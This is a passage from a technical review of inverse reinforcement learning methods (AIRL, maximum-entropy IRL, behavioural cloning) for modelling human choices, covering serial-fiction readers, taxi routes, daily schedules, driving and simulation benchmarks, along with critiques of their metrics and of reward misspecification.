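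The number of types need not be finite either. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave the reward a hidden context variable, which the model infers from a demonstration. After training on demonstrations of several related tasks, the model could infer the reward for a new task of similar structure from a single demonstration. They tested it on continuous control tasks, where one demonstration shows the demonstrator's goal much more clearly than a single reading history usually does.

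### Readers who pay and readers who wait

Lee, Sudhir and Wang used 15 months of records from a fiction platform where readers decide whether to leave or continue to the next episode by paying or waiting. Their choices depend on the platform's rules and on the story, so the researchers included the chapter text in the state. Neural networks estimate the reward from a numerical representation of the text.

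Because the state includes text, a transition rule would have to give the probability of every possible next chapter. Rawat and Rust describe the study as model-free because it uses the chapters that actually followed instead of estimating such a rule. They note that readers' decisions still depend on what they believe will come next, and that it is unclear how to specify or estimate those beliefs. Using the actual chapters amounts to assuming that readers' expectations are right on average. Readers also cannot be sure what the next chapter will contain, so AIRL's difficulty with random transitions could bias the estimated rewards.

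As in the two-episode serial, the researchers anchored the rewards by setting the reward for leaving and the potential of the final state to zero, so their estimates depend on the same assumption about readers who leave.

The estimates revealed two dominant segments, which the researchers named "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read". According to Lee's *Selected Abstracts*, these account for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. The researchers then solved the model again under different pricing rules and reported three results:

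- Free access can lead the same user to buy more later. For readers with a high willingness to pay, free episodes help them get through weaker parts of the story.
- Delays before free access can shift reading towards paid episodes.
- Prices that take account of the content bring in more money without reducing overall use. The platform would charge for highly engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free.

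The mechanism behind the first result also applies to the two-episode serial. Suppose that paying for an episode lowers the reward for reading it by 1. If the publisher charges for both episodes, 47 per cent of fans buy episode 2. If episode 1 is free, more fans reach episode 2, and the share of all fans who buy it rises to 62 per cent. Among casual readers, the share rises only from 3 to 7 per cent. But the average number of purchases per fan falls from 1.08 to 0.62, because nobody pays for episode 1. Giving away episode 1 therefore raises revenue only if there are enough later episodes to make up for the lost sales.

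These predictions come from a fitted model, and neither Rawat and Rust nor Lee's abstract mentions a field experiment that tests them. The nearest evidence comes from another study, *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, in which Lee, Vineet Kumar and K. Sudhir analysed a natural experiment on a US fiction platform that shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts. They matched similar series and compared changes across 10,000 series and more than a million users.

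Shorter waits substantially increased total reading, among both new and existing readers. Moderate cuts to the wait could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could replace purchases with free reading. Strong cliffhangers reduced this loss, because they led readers to pay even when the wait was very short. The results fit the model's prediction that delays can push people towards paying, and they support its emphasis on content. They don't validate its numerical predictions, because the experiment changed waiting times and did not test the paywall placements derived from the model.

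### Simulated viewers and readers

Real records do not reveal anyone's true type or reward, so econirl's developers tested the method on simulated people. In econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types*, a viewer opens a feed and, at each step, either picks one of three categories of content or leaves. The viewer tires of the category they watch and regains interest in the other two.

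The simulation has 65 states and two equally common types of viewer. Binge viewers put a weight of 4.00 on enjoyment and almost none on the penalties for tiring of a category and for time spent. Samplers put 0.50 on enjoyment and 3.00 on each penalty, so they switch more and leave sooner. The developers simulated 250 viewers for 40 periods each and did not include the types in the data given to the estimators.

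AIRL with two hidden types sorted 249 of the 250 viewers (99.6 per cent) correctly. The next table gives the total variation distance between each estimated policy and the true one, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

| Method | Binge viewers | Samplers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, two hidden types | 0.331 | 0.640 | 0.49 |
| AIRL, one reward | 0.364 | 0.960 | 0.66 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, one reward | 0.094 | 0.892 | 0.49 |

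These distances do not support the developers' conclusion that the method recovers both types. A distance of 0.640 means 64 per cent of the choice probability is on the wrong actions, and econirl elsewhere treats a distance above 0.10 as a warning sign. The hidden-type model is more accurate for samplers than the single-reward models, but much less accurate for binge viewers than maximum-entropy IRL with one reward. Those two methods have the same average error.

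Viewers can be sorted into groups almost perfectly even when the estimated policies are poor, because sorting only requires comparing the policies with each other. A viewer ends up in the right group if their choices are more likely under that group's estimated policy than under the other group's. Small differences in likelihood also multiply over a viewer's history. If each choice is on average 1.2 times as likely under the right group's policy, 20 choices favour that group by about 38 to 1.

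Samplers leave early and so supply few viewing decisions, which may partly explain why their policy is the worse of the two. The comparison also changes the number of types and the estimation method at once. A fairer test would fit maximum-entropy IRL with two hidden types. With groups this well sorted, an analyst could even fit maximum-entropy IRL to each group separately.

A second simulation resembles the fiction platform more closely. Readers choose whether to read, wait or leave, and the model has 61 states and 20 reward features. Each reader has records from several books, and the two types of reader differ in how much they respond to quality and to price. The method sorted 89.5 per cent of histories correctly, fewer than in the viewer study, but the larger of the two policy distances was only 0.0591. Types that behave similarly are harder to tell apart, and sorting them wrongly matters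 less.

econirl's *Counterfactuals* reports how well the rewards predicted behaviour after three kinds of change. The measure is regret, the value lost by following the predicted policy instead of the best one. The developers had set 0.12 as the highest acceptable value.

| Change | Largest regret of the two types |
|---|---|
| A payoff changes | 0.0145 |
| An action becomes unavailable | 0.0069 |
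| Actions lead to different next states | 0.1189 |

The developers attribute the last figure to the difficulty of transferring a reward to new dynamics, where approximation errors matter more. The other two changes are also easier because, as the shaping proof implies, their effects on choices are the same whichever fitting reward the analyst uses. A model could therefore pass both tests with badly wrong rewards. Only the change in transitions tests whether the anchors and the training found the right reward for each type, and the method passed that test by 0.0011.

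Conditions in this simulation were favourable. The true reward for leaving was zero, the estimator had the correct number of types, and even the rarest action made up 20 per cent of choices, according to econirl's *Pre-Estimation Checks*. On a real platform, readers may rarely leave at any given chapter, which makes the anchor less precise. econirl's *Serialized-Content Example* states that the simulation is not a replication of Lee, Sudhir and Wang's results, because their data are proprietary.

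### How much history each person must supply

One serial per reader is not enough to distinguish fans from casual readers. Each reader leaves at once, leaves after episode 1, or finishes. The frequencies of these outcomes give two independent numbers, but the two-type model has five unknowns: two reading rates for each type and the share of fans. A one-type model already fits the frequencies perfectly. If the rewards can take any form, an exact version of the EM loop stops after one round at a split that depends entirely on the starting values.

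Records of two similar serials per reader are still not enough to determine the five unknowns, because the patterns that two types can produce then depend on only four independent numbers. Records of three are enough in principle. A longer serial can also help if the model assumes that the same few preferences govern many episodes.

Assigning individuals to types takes more history than detecting that the types exist. If the analyst knew both groups' true reading rates, the best possible rule would sort 82 per cent of readers correctly after one serial, 92 per cent after three and 96 per cent after five. Accuracy would be somewhat lower if the rates were estimated or the types were more alike.

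econirl first calculates type probabilities for each history and then moves those of the same person towards one another. This step needs at least two histories per person. People with only one still help to estimate the shares of the types. Long records bring their own risk, because someone's tastes or income may change over 15 months, and the model would have to describe them as a single type throughout.

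### How many types to assume

Adding types makes the model more flexible, so a better fit to the records used for estimation is weak evidence that the types are real. In a more demanding check, the analyst infers each person's type from their earlier histories and predicts their later ones. In the serial, the two-type model predicts that 82 per cent of those who finished the first serial will read the opening of the next, compared with 50 per cent of those who left at once. The pooled model predicts 66 per cent for both groups.

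*Does Latent Context Help?* recommends comparing a hidden-context model with a single shared model that can represent equally complicated rewards. If the shared model is simpler, an improvement may come from the extra flexibility rather than from hidden differences. The paper also recommends looking beyond the likelihood of the next action. For a publisher, this could mean checking how many readers reach each episode and how many pay.

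Estimation can fail by assigning almost everyone to one type, either because the types behave too similarly or because the starting values were poor. Running the loop from several starting points helps to identify which cause is responsible. econirl can prevent a share from falling to zero by adding a constant to each average type probability before rescaling. With two types and a constant of 0.05, average probabilities of 2 and 98 per cent become shares of about 6 and 94 per cent, however many people are in the data. An analyst who uses this setting should therefore check the averages without the constant before concluding that a small type exists.

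The types are numbered arbitrarily, so fans may be type 1 in one run and type 2 in the next. Before comparing runs, the analyst has to match types by their policies or rewards. If three types appear in every run but two have nearly the same policy and respond alike to the change under study, merging those two has little effect on the prediction. If a third type changes the prediction substantially, as the second does for the cancelled serial, the analyst should report the predictions with two types and with three.

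## Comparisons on human and simulated choice data

Researchers have compared AIRL with behavioural cloning, which is faster and easier to train, on records of taxi routes, daily schedules and students' study choices. Nobody knows the true reward behind such records, so the comparisons measure how well each model reproduces what people did. Simulated data allow a stricter test, because the analyst sets the reward before generating the choices and can compare it with the reward AIRL recovers.

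### Taxi routes in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, adapted AIRL to predict taxi drivers' routes through part of Shanghai. The road network has 712 links, each a stretch of road between junctions. The state is the link the taxi is on, and the action is one of up to eight directions. Zhao and Liang dropped trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80 per cent of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. That left 24,470 trips.

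Standard AIRL did badly in preliminary runs. Its reward depended only on the link and the direction, and some simulated taxis drove in circles and never arrived. Zhao and Liang therefore made the policy, the reward and the potential depend on several features of the remaining trip, such as the shortest distance to the destination and the number of turns on the way.

With 10,000 training trips, these features reduced the edit distance from 0.829 to 0.228. Edit distance is the number of links that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a simulated route into the real one, divided by the real route's length, so a lower value means a closer match.

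The researchers compared AIRL with five other models:

- a path-size logit, which chooses among five candidate routes and corrects for overlaps between them;
- a version of that model with a neural network in place of the linear score;
- a recursive logit, which chooses one link at a time and looks ahead, much like maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward;
- a behavioural clone with the same policy network as AIRL;
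- GAIL, also with the same policy network.

The clone, GAIL and AIRL all clearly beat the three logit models, and AIRL did best on every measure. The results are averages over five splits of the data, with three training runs for each.

Much of the gain over the logit models probably comes from the neural network and the fuller set of features rather than from adversarial training. The clone had both, without adversarial training, and it also beat the recursive logit, which had a linear reward and no features of the remaining trip. Zhao and Liang did not test maximum-entropy IRL with a neural reward and the same features, a comparison that would have shown how much the adversarial part contributes.

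The comparison with the clone is more informative. AIRL's advantage was largest when data were scarce. On destinations absent from the training data, the clone was much worse than AIRL after 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as good after 10,000. The clone also predicted the amount of traffic on each link nearly as well as AIRL.

Zhao and Liang attribute the clone's weakness to treating each decision as independent. AIRL also likely benefits from training on simulated trips between randomly drawn origins and destinations, which teach it about parts of the network that 100 real trips never reach. AIRL assigned a higher probability to held-out routes than the clone did. Cloning maximises this probability on the training data, so with unlimited data and perfect training, no model with the same policy network could beat the clone on it. AIRL's lead therefore suggests that the clone overfitted,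 and stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

Training on 10,000 trips took 5.1 hours for AIRL, 3.2 hours for the clone and four minutes for the recursive logit. With 100 trips, AIRL took 100 minutes and the clone took two.

The features that made AIRL work also make its reward harder to interpret. Zhao and Liang measured how much each input changes the learned reward and found that the remaining distance matters most. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that drivers prefer shorter routes, though the conclusion is surely true. The remaining distance depends only on the state and is zero at the destination, so it can serve as a shaping potential, and drivers' choices do not determine how much of it the reward contains. In maximum-entropy IRL, the planner computes the value of being near the destination, whereas the reward learned by AIRL may already contain part of that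 value.

The researchers also tested the policies with one link closed. They recalculated the distances for the new network and gave them to the policies trained on the old one. AIRL's predicted detours looked sensible, but this procedure never uses the learned reward, and a clone can adapt in the same way. There were no records of what drivers do when that link is closed.

In a final experiment on differences between drivers, Zhao and Liang let the model learn a short list of numbers describing each of the 50 drivers with the most trips. The average log-probability of a held-out route rose from −4.206 to −3.869, which makes the real route about 1.4 times as likely. Edit distance fell only from 0.245 to 0.223.

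### Daily schedules in Singapore

Liang and colleagues had one day of activities, divided into 96 quarter-hours, for each of 21,936 people in the Singapore travel survey. They trained the models on 17,549 people and tested them on the other 4,387. For each test person, a model received only personal attributes such as age, income and employment, and simulated the whole day by drawing one activity after another from its choice probabilities.

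| Model | Accuracy | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.603 | 0.394 | 0.652 |
| Multinomial logit | 0.749 | 0.243 | 0.838 |
| Behavioural clone | 0.773 | 0.217 | 0.863 |
| AIRL | 0.804 | 0.189 | 0.876 |

Accuracy is the share of quarter-hours in which the simulated and real activities match. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of activities in the simulated day also occur in the real one. The Markov chain does poorly because it uses only the time and the current activity.

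AIRL leads the clone by 3.1 percentage points, or about 45 minutes of the day. Both use the same policy network, so the difference comes from training. Liang and colleagues attribute it to AIRL's ability to account for long-term rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL also accounts for long-term rewards, but they did not include it, so we cannot tell from the table whether adversarial training helped.

Given the number of test people, each model's accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.0075, so the choice of test people is unlikely to explain the gap. But the researchers report one split of the data and no repeated training runs, even though adversarial training can give different results from different starting values.

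### Reading the Singapore policy

A neural network's weights are hard to interpret, so Liang and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the policy's output, a technique called distillation. They gave a multinomial logit the same inputs as the policy and trained it to reproduce the policy's probability for each activity. If the policy assigns 95 per cent to staying at home and 5 per cent to setting off, the logit is trained to match those probabilities rather than to predict the activity the person chose. They then interpreted the logit's coefficients.

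The logit has a separate coefficient for each combination of input and activity, and only the differences between an input's coefficients affect the choice. For being female, the coefficient is 0.049 for home and −0.133 for travel. The difference of −0.182 means that a woman at home has about 17 per cent lower odds of setting off in the next quarter-hour than an otherwise identical man in the same situation. Liang and colleagues mostly read the coefficients one at a time, which can mislead because adding the same number to all five coefficients for an input leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

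Some of the logit's largest coefficients reflect the model's rules rather than people's habits. For someone at home, the coefficient for being at work in the next interval is −16.2, because the model requires a journey in between, which makes this step impossible.

The researchers checked the coefficients by refitting the logit on 100 random samples of the observations, and most kept the same sign. But they did not retrain AIRL for each sample, so the resulting intervals leave out uncertainty about the policy.

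### Reading the Singapore rewards

For the reward, Liang and colleagues calculated a value for every quarter-hour of each person's day and reported several patterns:

- Starting a journey usually has the lowest reward of the day, which they explain by people's dislike of travelling.
- The reward for an activity first rises with its duration and later falls, which they take as a sign of a preferred duration.
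- The discounted total for the day, which they call the return, is highest for regular school days, followed by regular working days.
- Women make up about 20 per cent of the quarter of people with the highest returns and more than 70 per cent of the quarter with the lowest.

They suggest that women's returns may be lower because housework does not generate socially recognised value.

We can test these interpretations with the equations of AIRL. At equilibrium with deterministic transitions, the score $g+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ equals the log of the choice probability. If we add up this equation over a day of $T$ steps, the potentials cancel except at the two ends:

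$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)=h(s_0)-\gamma^T h(s_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The two-episode serial confirms this. A reader who finishes it receives $-0.5+0.9\times1=0.4$. The right-hand side is $1.091+\log0.664+0.9\log0.731$, which is also 0.4.

With $h$ set to zero at the end of the day, the return is therefore the potential of the starting state plus the discounted log-probability of the day. For people who start in the same state with the same attributes, a higher return means a more probable day. Regular school days have the highest returns because they are easy to predict. If the researchers used the whole score $f$ as the reward, the return is only the discounted log-probability.

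The same reasoning could explain the low reward for starting a journey. People in the survey made about 2.3 trips a day, so they set off in roughly 2.4 per cent of quarter-hours. The log-probability of setting off is therefore about −3.7, whereas that of continuing the same activity is close to zero. Someone who loved travelling but made only two trips a day could produce the same pattern. The effect of duration has a similar explanation, since the probability of leaving an activity changes with the time already spent on it.

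Comparisons between women and men have a further problem, because the potential $h$ takes personal attributes as inputs and the model can therefore shift the reward separately for each kind of person. Adding 10 to the starting potential of every woman, and adjusting $g$ to match, would raise all women's returns by 10 without changing any choice probability. The ranking of women and men by return is therefore not evidence about who gains more from their day.

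Liang and colleagues also sorted people into four groups by their sequences of rewards. One group is mostly students, one is mostly full-time employees, one is mostly homemakers and retired people, and one is a mix of students and employees. This is expected because the reward network takes both the activity and the type of employment as inputs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established how well these rewards match what people feel. Asking survey participants how much they enjoyed each part of the day could test this.

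### Human-like driving

Driving models have to run for a long time without human correction, so compounding errors matter more than in a single prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes an early study that trained GAIL on highway recordings. The simulated cars kept their lanes and followed other cars more realistically than those trained by behavioural cloning, especially in longer simulations. The survey also mentions two highway studies that used AIRL, one of which added extra rewards to stabilise training.

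Other researchers have had to correct AIRL's tendency to end a simulation early. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), the policy receives a bonus of 5 at every step to encourage it to keep driving. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) explains that a fixed bonus may not be enough, because the policy has less incentive to avoid crashing or leaving the road as the classifier gets better at spotting simulated cars. It proposes a bonus that changes during training to keep the average signal at a chosen level.

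This correction is reasonable when a simulation can end early only through an accident, which human drivers almost always avoid, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of people who are free to leave. For example, adding 5 to every transition in the serial would raise the predicted share of readers who start it from 66 to 99 per cent.

Some driving studies use AIRL mainly to learn about preferences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, asked whether drivers behave differently when someone tailgates them. They selected 1,024 episodes from drone recordings of a German motorway in which the car behind was at most one second away, and 465 in which it was at least three seconds away.

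Liu and colleagues first compared 81 pairs of episodes in which the car in front had a similar speed profile. Tailgated drivers stayed an average of 2.48 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 3.67 seconds for drivers who were not tailgated. The researchers then trained AIRL on each type of episode. For tailgated drivers, the learned reward was positive mostly when they were closing in on the car ahead. For the others, it was positive over a wider range of speeds and distances, which the researchers interpret as greater freedom to choose a driving style.

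The difference in following distance is the stronger evidence, though traffic density may explain some of it. Comparing where the two rewards are positive tells us little, because if the process cannot end early, adding a constant to every reward can make the positive region any size without changing any choices. Liu and colleagues trained the two models separately, so the two rewards could include different constants. They judged the fit from example trajectories and did not compare AIRL with a clone or with maximum-entropy IRL.

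### Simulations with a known reward

Two simulations from the econirl package compare the methods on data with a known answer. *Bus engine replacement* (2026) uses a small version of Rust's problem. A manager either keeps an engine, at a cost that rises by 0.01 with each of 20 mileage levels, or replaces it at a cost of 2. Mileage rises by a random amount each period. The developers generated 80 decisions for each of 500 buses and repeated the exercise three times.

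econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026) has 500 simulated travellers crossing a grid of 64 squares, always from the same corner to a goal in the opposite one. Moves are deterministic, and there are five of them, including staying put. Most travellers keep to the direct paths, so the data contain few decisions in the other squares.

The next table shows the total variation distance between the estimated and true policies. For the buses, it also shows the value lost by applying the estimated model after the transitions change. The last row gives the results for Rust's maximum-likelihood estimator, which solves the planning problem exactly for each candidate reward.

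| Method | Bus: policy error | Bus: loss after change | Bus: seconds | Grid: policy error | Grid: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | – | 0.130 | 0.2 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, causal | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 8.6 | 0.363 | 251.1 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, path version | 0.065 | 0.0702 | 9.4 | 0.257 | 22.5 |
| AIRL | 0.053 | 0.0140 | 132.5 | 0.615 | 113.7 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 4.2 | 0.0004 | 12.0 |

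On the bus data, causal maximum-entropy IRL did as well as maximum likelihood, as the theory predicts. AIRL's error corresponded to about five percentage points in the probability of replacing an engine, which is large when the true probability is 12 per cent for an engine with no mileage. AIRL also took about 15 times as long as causal maximum-entropy IRL. It did better than the path version, which wrongly treats the random mileage as something the manager can influence, and its loss after the change was a fifth of the path version's.

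A method can estimate choice probabilities accurately and still recover a poor reward, as a neural version of causal maximum-entropy IRL did on the buses. Its policy error was only 0.009, lower than AIRL's, but its loss after the transitions changed was 1.63, more than 100 times AIRL's.

On the grid, the clone beat AIRL and both versions of maximum-entropy IRL, and it took a fraction of a second. AIRL's error of 0.615 is very large. A policy that picks among the five moves at random is only 0.6 away from one that splits its choices equally between right and down.

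The grid results reflect differences in software as well as in methods. Maximum likelihood fits the same kind of noisy planner and matched the true policy almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to recover it. Causal maximum-entropy IRL broke down in one of its three runs, which raised its average error. AIRL did not meet its convergence criterion in any run of either simulation.

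econirl's developers omit losses after a change from the grid results because they consider the reward unidentified. They argue that the penalty for each step and the penalty for distance are the same for every action in a square, and so cancel out of the choice probabilities. That would be true for someone who ignored the future. For a planner, these penalties affect the value of the next square and therefore the choice of move. The shaping proof leaves only one combination of the three weights undetermined, a trade-off between the step penalty and the bonus for reaching the goal.

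Both simulations have at most 64 states, known transitions and a short list of correct features, which favours methods that plan exactly. AIRL is meant for problems too large for exact planning. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in one pass through the Bellman equation can be proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The simulations show that AIRL is a poor choice for small problems but provide little evidence about large ones.

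### What the metrics reward

Accuracy and edit distance have a drawback for modelling noisy choices, because they can favour a policy that is less random than people are. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. A model that draws from these true probabilities matches a randomly chosen person with probability

$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58.$$

If people choose A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise, a model that always chooses A matches 70 per cent of their choices, although it implies that nobody chooses B. A model that chooses A with probability $q$ has an expected accuracy of $0.3+0.4q$, which is highest at $q=1$. The average log-likelihood, $0.7\log q+0.3\log(1-q)$, is instead highest at the true value, $q=0.7$.

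| Model's probability of A | Expected accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (true) | 58% | −0.611 |
| 0.8 | 62% | −0.639 |
| 0.9 | 66% | −0.765 |
| 1 | 70% | minus infinity |

The same thing happens with whole histories. A simulated reader who follows the true policy for the serial has the same history as a random real reader 38 per cent of the time. A model in which everyone finishes both episodes matches 49 per cent of the time, but it predicts that twice as many readers will finish as actually do.

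This could account for AIRL's lead in Singapore. In the 70–30 example, raising the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.78 improves accuracy by 3.2 points, about the same as AIRL's 3.1-point margin over the clone. AIRL's training signal also penalises a policy relatively little for omitting some human behaviour, which can make the policy less varied than people are.

The distillation experiment gives some support to this explanation. The logit's accuracy was 0.750 when Liang and colleagues trained it on people's real choices, and 0.775, slightly higher than the neural clone's, when they trained it only on the AIRL policy's probabilities. The two logits have the same form and inputs, so if both fits converged, the second cannot have a higher likelihood on the real training choices than the first. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy, because there were about 1.7 million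 training decisions. The second logit may be less random, and it may also make errors that do less damage over a simulated day. Held-out log-likelihoods would help to settle this, but the study does not report them.

The Shanghai comparison is less vulnerable because it includes held-out log-probability and a measure of how closely the simulated mix of routes matches the real one. But its edit distance has the same problem, and more severely. When several real trips share an origin and destination, the metric compares the simulated route with each and keeps the best match. For one origin and destination, 59 recorded trips followed 12 different routes. If all 12 were in the test data, a model that sent every taxi along the least popular one would get a perfect score on this metric.

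### What a fair comparison needs

The main measure should be the average log-likelihood of held-out people's choices, because no model can score better in expectation than the true choice probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues used it in *TrajGAIL* to compare versions of GAIL on public-transport trips in Shenzhen. The standard version, which received only the current state, scored −1.05. Adding the last nine steps to the state raised the score to −0.23, and a more advanced network that used the entire history reached −0.22. Nearly all of the improvement came from the extra information, so comparisons should give each method the same inputs.

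Likelihood tests a model only in situations that real people reached, so the analyst should also simulate complete histories and compare their occupancies with those in the human data. Zhang and colleagues compared the distribution of trip lengths, which would show whether simulated passengers stop too early or too late.

Testing whether AIRL's reward predicts how people respond to new conditions requires records from before and after a real change. For a road closure, the analyst would estimate the reward from trips made before the closure, solve the planning problem on the new network, and compare the predicted routes with trips made afterward. The clone should receive the same updated distances. None of the human studies here includes this test, so they offer no direct evidence that the reward predicts such responses.

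Each method also needs several training runs and a similar amount of tuning. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2024) show how much this can matter in *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies*, a study of 53 university students using a probability tutor. For each problem, a student could solve it alone, work through it with the tutor or watch the tutor solve it. The models predicted these choices from 142 features of the student's activity so far.

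| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.354 |
| AIRL | 0.365 |
| GAIL | 0.387 |
| Energy-based distribution matching | 0.737 |

With three options, random guessing gives 0.333. AIRL beats the clone, but neither has learned much. The last method adds a term to the clone's usual log-likelihood objective so that the model also matches the situations students reach. Because the two objectives are so similar, a gap of 38 percentage points suggests something went wrong in fitting the clone.

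AIRL and GAIL had a different disadvantage because they need to simulate how all 142 features change after each choice, and Islam and colleagues describe accurate simulations of students as extremely difficult to build. The researchers chose every method's settings by cross-validation, but tuning every method the same way does not guarantee that every baseline works. A result close to random guessing is a reason to check the baseline before drawing conclusions from that result.

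The most useful missing baseline for human data is maximum-entropy IRL with the same reward network and inputs as AIRL. Comparing it with AIRL would isolate the effect of adversarial training, and comparing it with the behavioural clone would show what planning adds. The final table summarises the three methods, with training times for 10,000 trips in Shanghai and for econirl's two simulations.

| | Behavioural cloning | Maximum-entropy IRL | AIRL |
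|---|---|---|---|
| Data needs | States and actions | States and actions, a transition rule or simulator, and reward features or a network | States, actions and next states, and a transition rule or simulator |
| Outputs | Policy | Reward, and the policy that follows from it | Policy, reward and potential |
| Cost | One supervised fit: 3.2 hours in Shanghai, 0.2 seconds on the grid | Repeated planning: 9 seconds on the buses, 251 seconds on the grid | Repeated simulation and training: 5.1 hours in Shanghai, about two minutes on each simulation |
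| Main failures | Errors accumulate when data are scarce, and predictions ignore how people anticipate new rules | Missing features distort the reward, and exact planning becomes too expensive in large problems | Training may not settle, random transitions can bias the reward, and the policy may be less varied than people |
| Reading the reward as preferences | Not possible, since there is no reward | Requires a justified anchor, a restriction on the reward or data from different rules | Has the same requirements, and training must also have reached equilibrium |

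## People who do not plan as the model assumes

AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL both find the reward that would make a particular planner choose as people did. This planner has stable preferences and correct beliefs about what follows each action. It discounts exponentially with a known discount factor, so a payoff $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, and its choices have logit noise of the same scale in every state. If people differ from this planner, the fitted reward changes to compensate.

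The discount factor is the simplest case. In the two-episode serial, with the reward for leaving correctly fixed at zero, the observed choices give log-odds of 0.682 for reading episode 1 and a value of 1.313 for episode 2. Neither number depends on $\gamma$, but the reward does:

$$r(1,\text{read})=0.682-1.313\,\gamma.$$

A reader with a discount factor of 0.9 who dislikes episode 1 (a reward of −0.5) produces the same records as a reader who ignores the future and likes it (a reward of +0.682). An analyst therefore cannot separate a reader's taste from their foresight using choices alone.

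Each of the other assumptions can fail in the same way. The next table describes four groups of readers who all read episode 1 at a rate of 66.4 per cent and episode 2 at a rate of 73.1 per cent. An analyst who uses the standard model with $\gamma=0.9$ estimates a reward of −0.5 for episode 1 in every group. If the publisher announces that it will cancel the serial with probability one half, the analyst predicts that 52.3 per cent of each group will read episode 1.

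| How the readers differ from the model | True reward, episode 1 | True reading rate after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the future | +0.68 | 66.4% |
| They already expected a cancellation half the time | +0.09 | 66.4% |
| They do not foresee that they will come to like episode 2 | +0.06 | 59.1% |
| Their choices at episode 1 are twice as noisy | +0.18 | 59.5% |

The readers in the second row wrongly believe that episode 2 will appear with probability 0.5, which has the same effect on their choices as halving the discount factor. The readers in the third row change their preferences once they finish episode 1. Before then, episode 2 appeals to them no more than leaving does, so they value it at only $\log 2=0.693$ when they plan.

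In all four rows, the analyst reports a dislike that the readers do not have and overstates the effect of the announcement. The analyst can also make the opposite error. Readers who expect a reward of 2 from episode 2 but get 1 have a true reward of −1.23 for episode 1. Only 43 per cent of them would start the serial after the announcement.

Records from before and after such an announcement can help. For readers who fit the model, the log-odds of reading episode 1 fall by 0.591, which equals half of $\gamma$ times the value of episode 2. We previously took $\gamma$ as known and used this fall to check the anchor. An analyst who trusts the anchor can use it to estimate the discount factor instead:

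$$\gamma=\frac{0.591}{0.5\times1.313}=0.9.$$

With 10,000 readers before and after, the standard error is about 0.05. The same records can be used to check either the anchor or the discount factor, but not both. Either use assumes that readers expected no cancellations before the announcement and believed it when it came.

### How much error the model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions still lead to the right reward. Let $f$ be the rule that the analyst assumes people use to turn a reward into a policy, and $g$ the rule they actually use. If the true reward is $R$, the analyst observes the policy $g(R)$ and chooses a reward $R'$ that satisfies

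$$f(R')=g(R).$$

The assumed rule $f$ is robust to the actual rule $g$ if every such $R'$ is equivalent to $R$. Equivalent rewards must rank all policies in the same order under the strict version of the definition, but only agree on which policies are best under a weaker one. The definition also requires that $f$ can explain any policy that $g$ produces, and that $f$ would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct.

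Under the strict version, the causal-entropy model behind maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL is robust only to a wrong noise scale, which just rescales the rewards and so leaves the ranking unchanged. This robustness does not extend to the fourth row of the table, where the noise differs between episodes.

An error in the transition rule violates even the weaker version. So does an error in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking, but left this for later work.

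Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the assumed model of behavior can cause a large error in the learned reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A model is $\epsilon$-robust if the distance between the learned and true rewards never exceeds $\epsilon$. If the discount factor or transition rule is even slightly wrong, the standard models are not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.

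Their explanation uses shaping, and it also works for the serial. Adding $0.9x$ to the reward for reading episode 1 and subtracting $x$ from both rewards at episode 2 changes no choice probability for a planner with a discount factor of 0.9, because the two changes cancel. For a planner with a discount factor of 0.89, the same changes make reading episode 1 more attractive by $0.01x$. If $x$ is 100, the log-odds of reading it rise by 1. The records place no limit on $x$, so it could be large enough to outweigh any preference.

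These are worst-case results, since a single pair of rewards is enough to break robustness. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid such results. In the serial, anchoring the reward for leaving at zero is one such restriction. It forces $x$ to be zero, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor then changes the reward for episode 1 by only 0.013.

Even when the reward for leaving is fixed at zero, a moderate error in the assumed discount factor can matter. If 95 per cent of readers continue each time in a long serial, the estimated reward for reading an episode in the middle is +0.10 with a discount factor of 0.95 and −0.02 with one of 0.99. Both discount factors are plausible, so whether readers appear to like the episode depends on which one the analyst assumes. The analyst should therefore report the reward for a range of discount factors.

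### Plans that people do not keep

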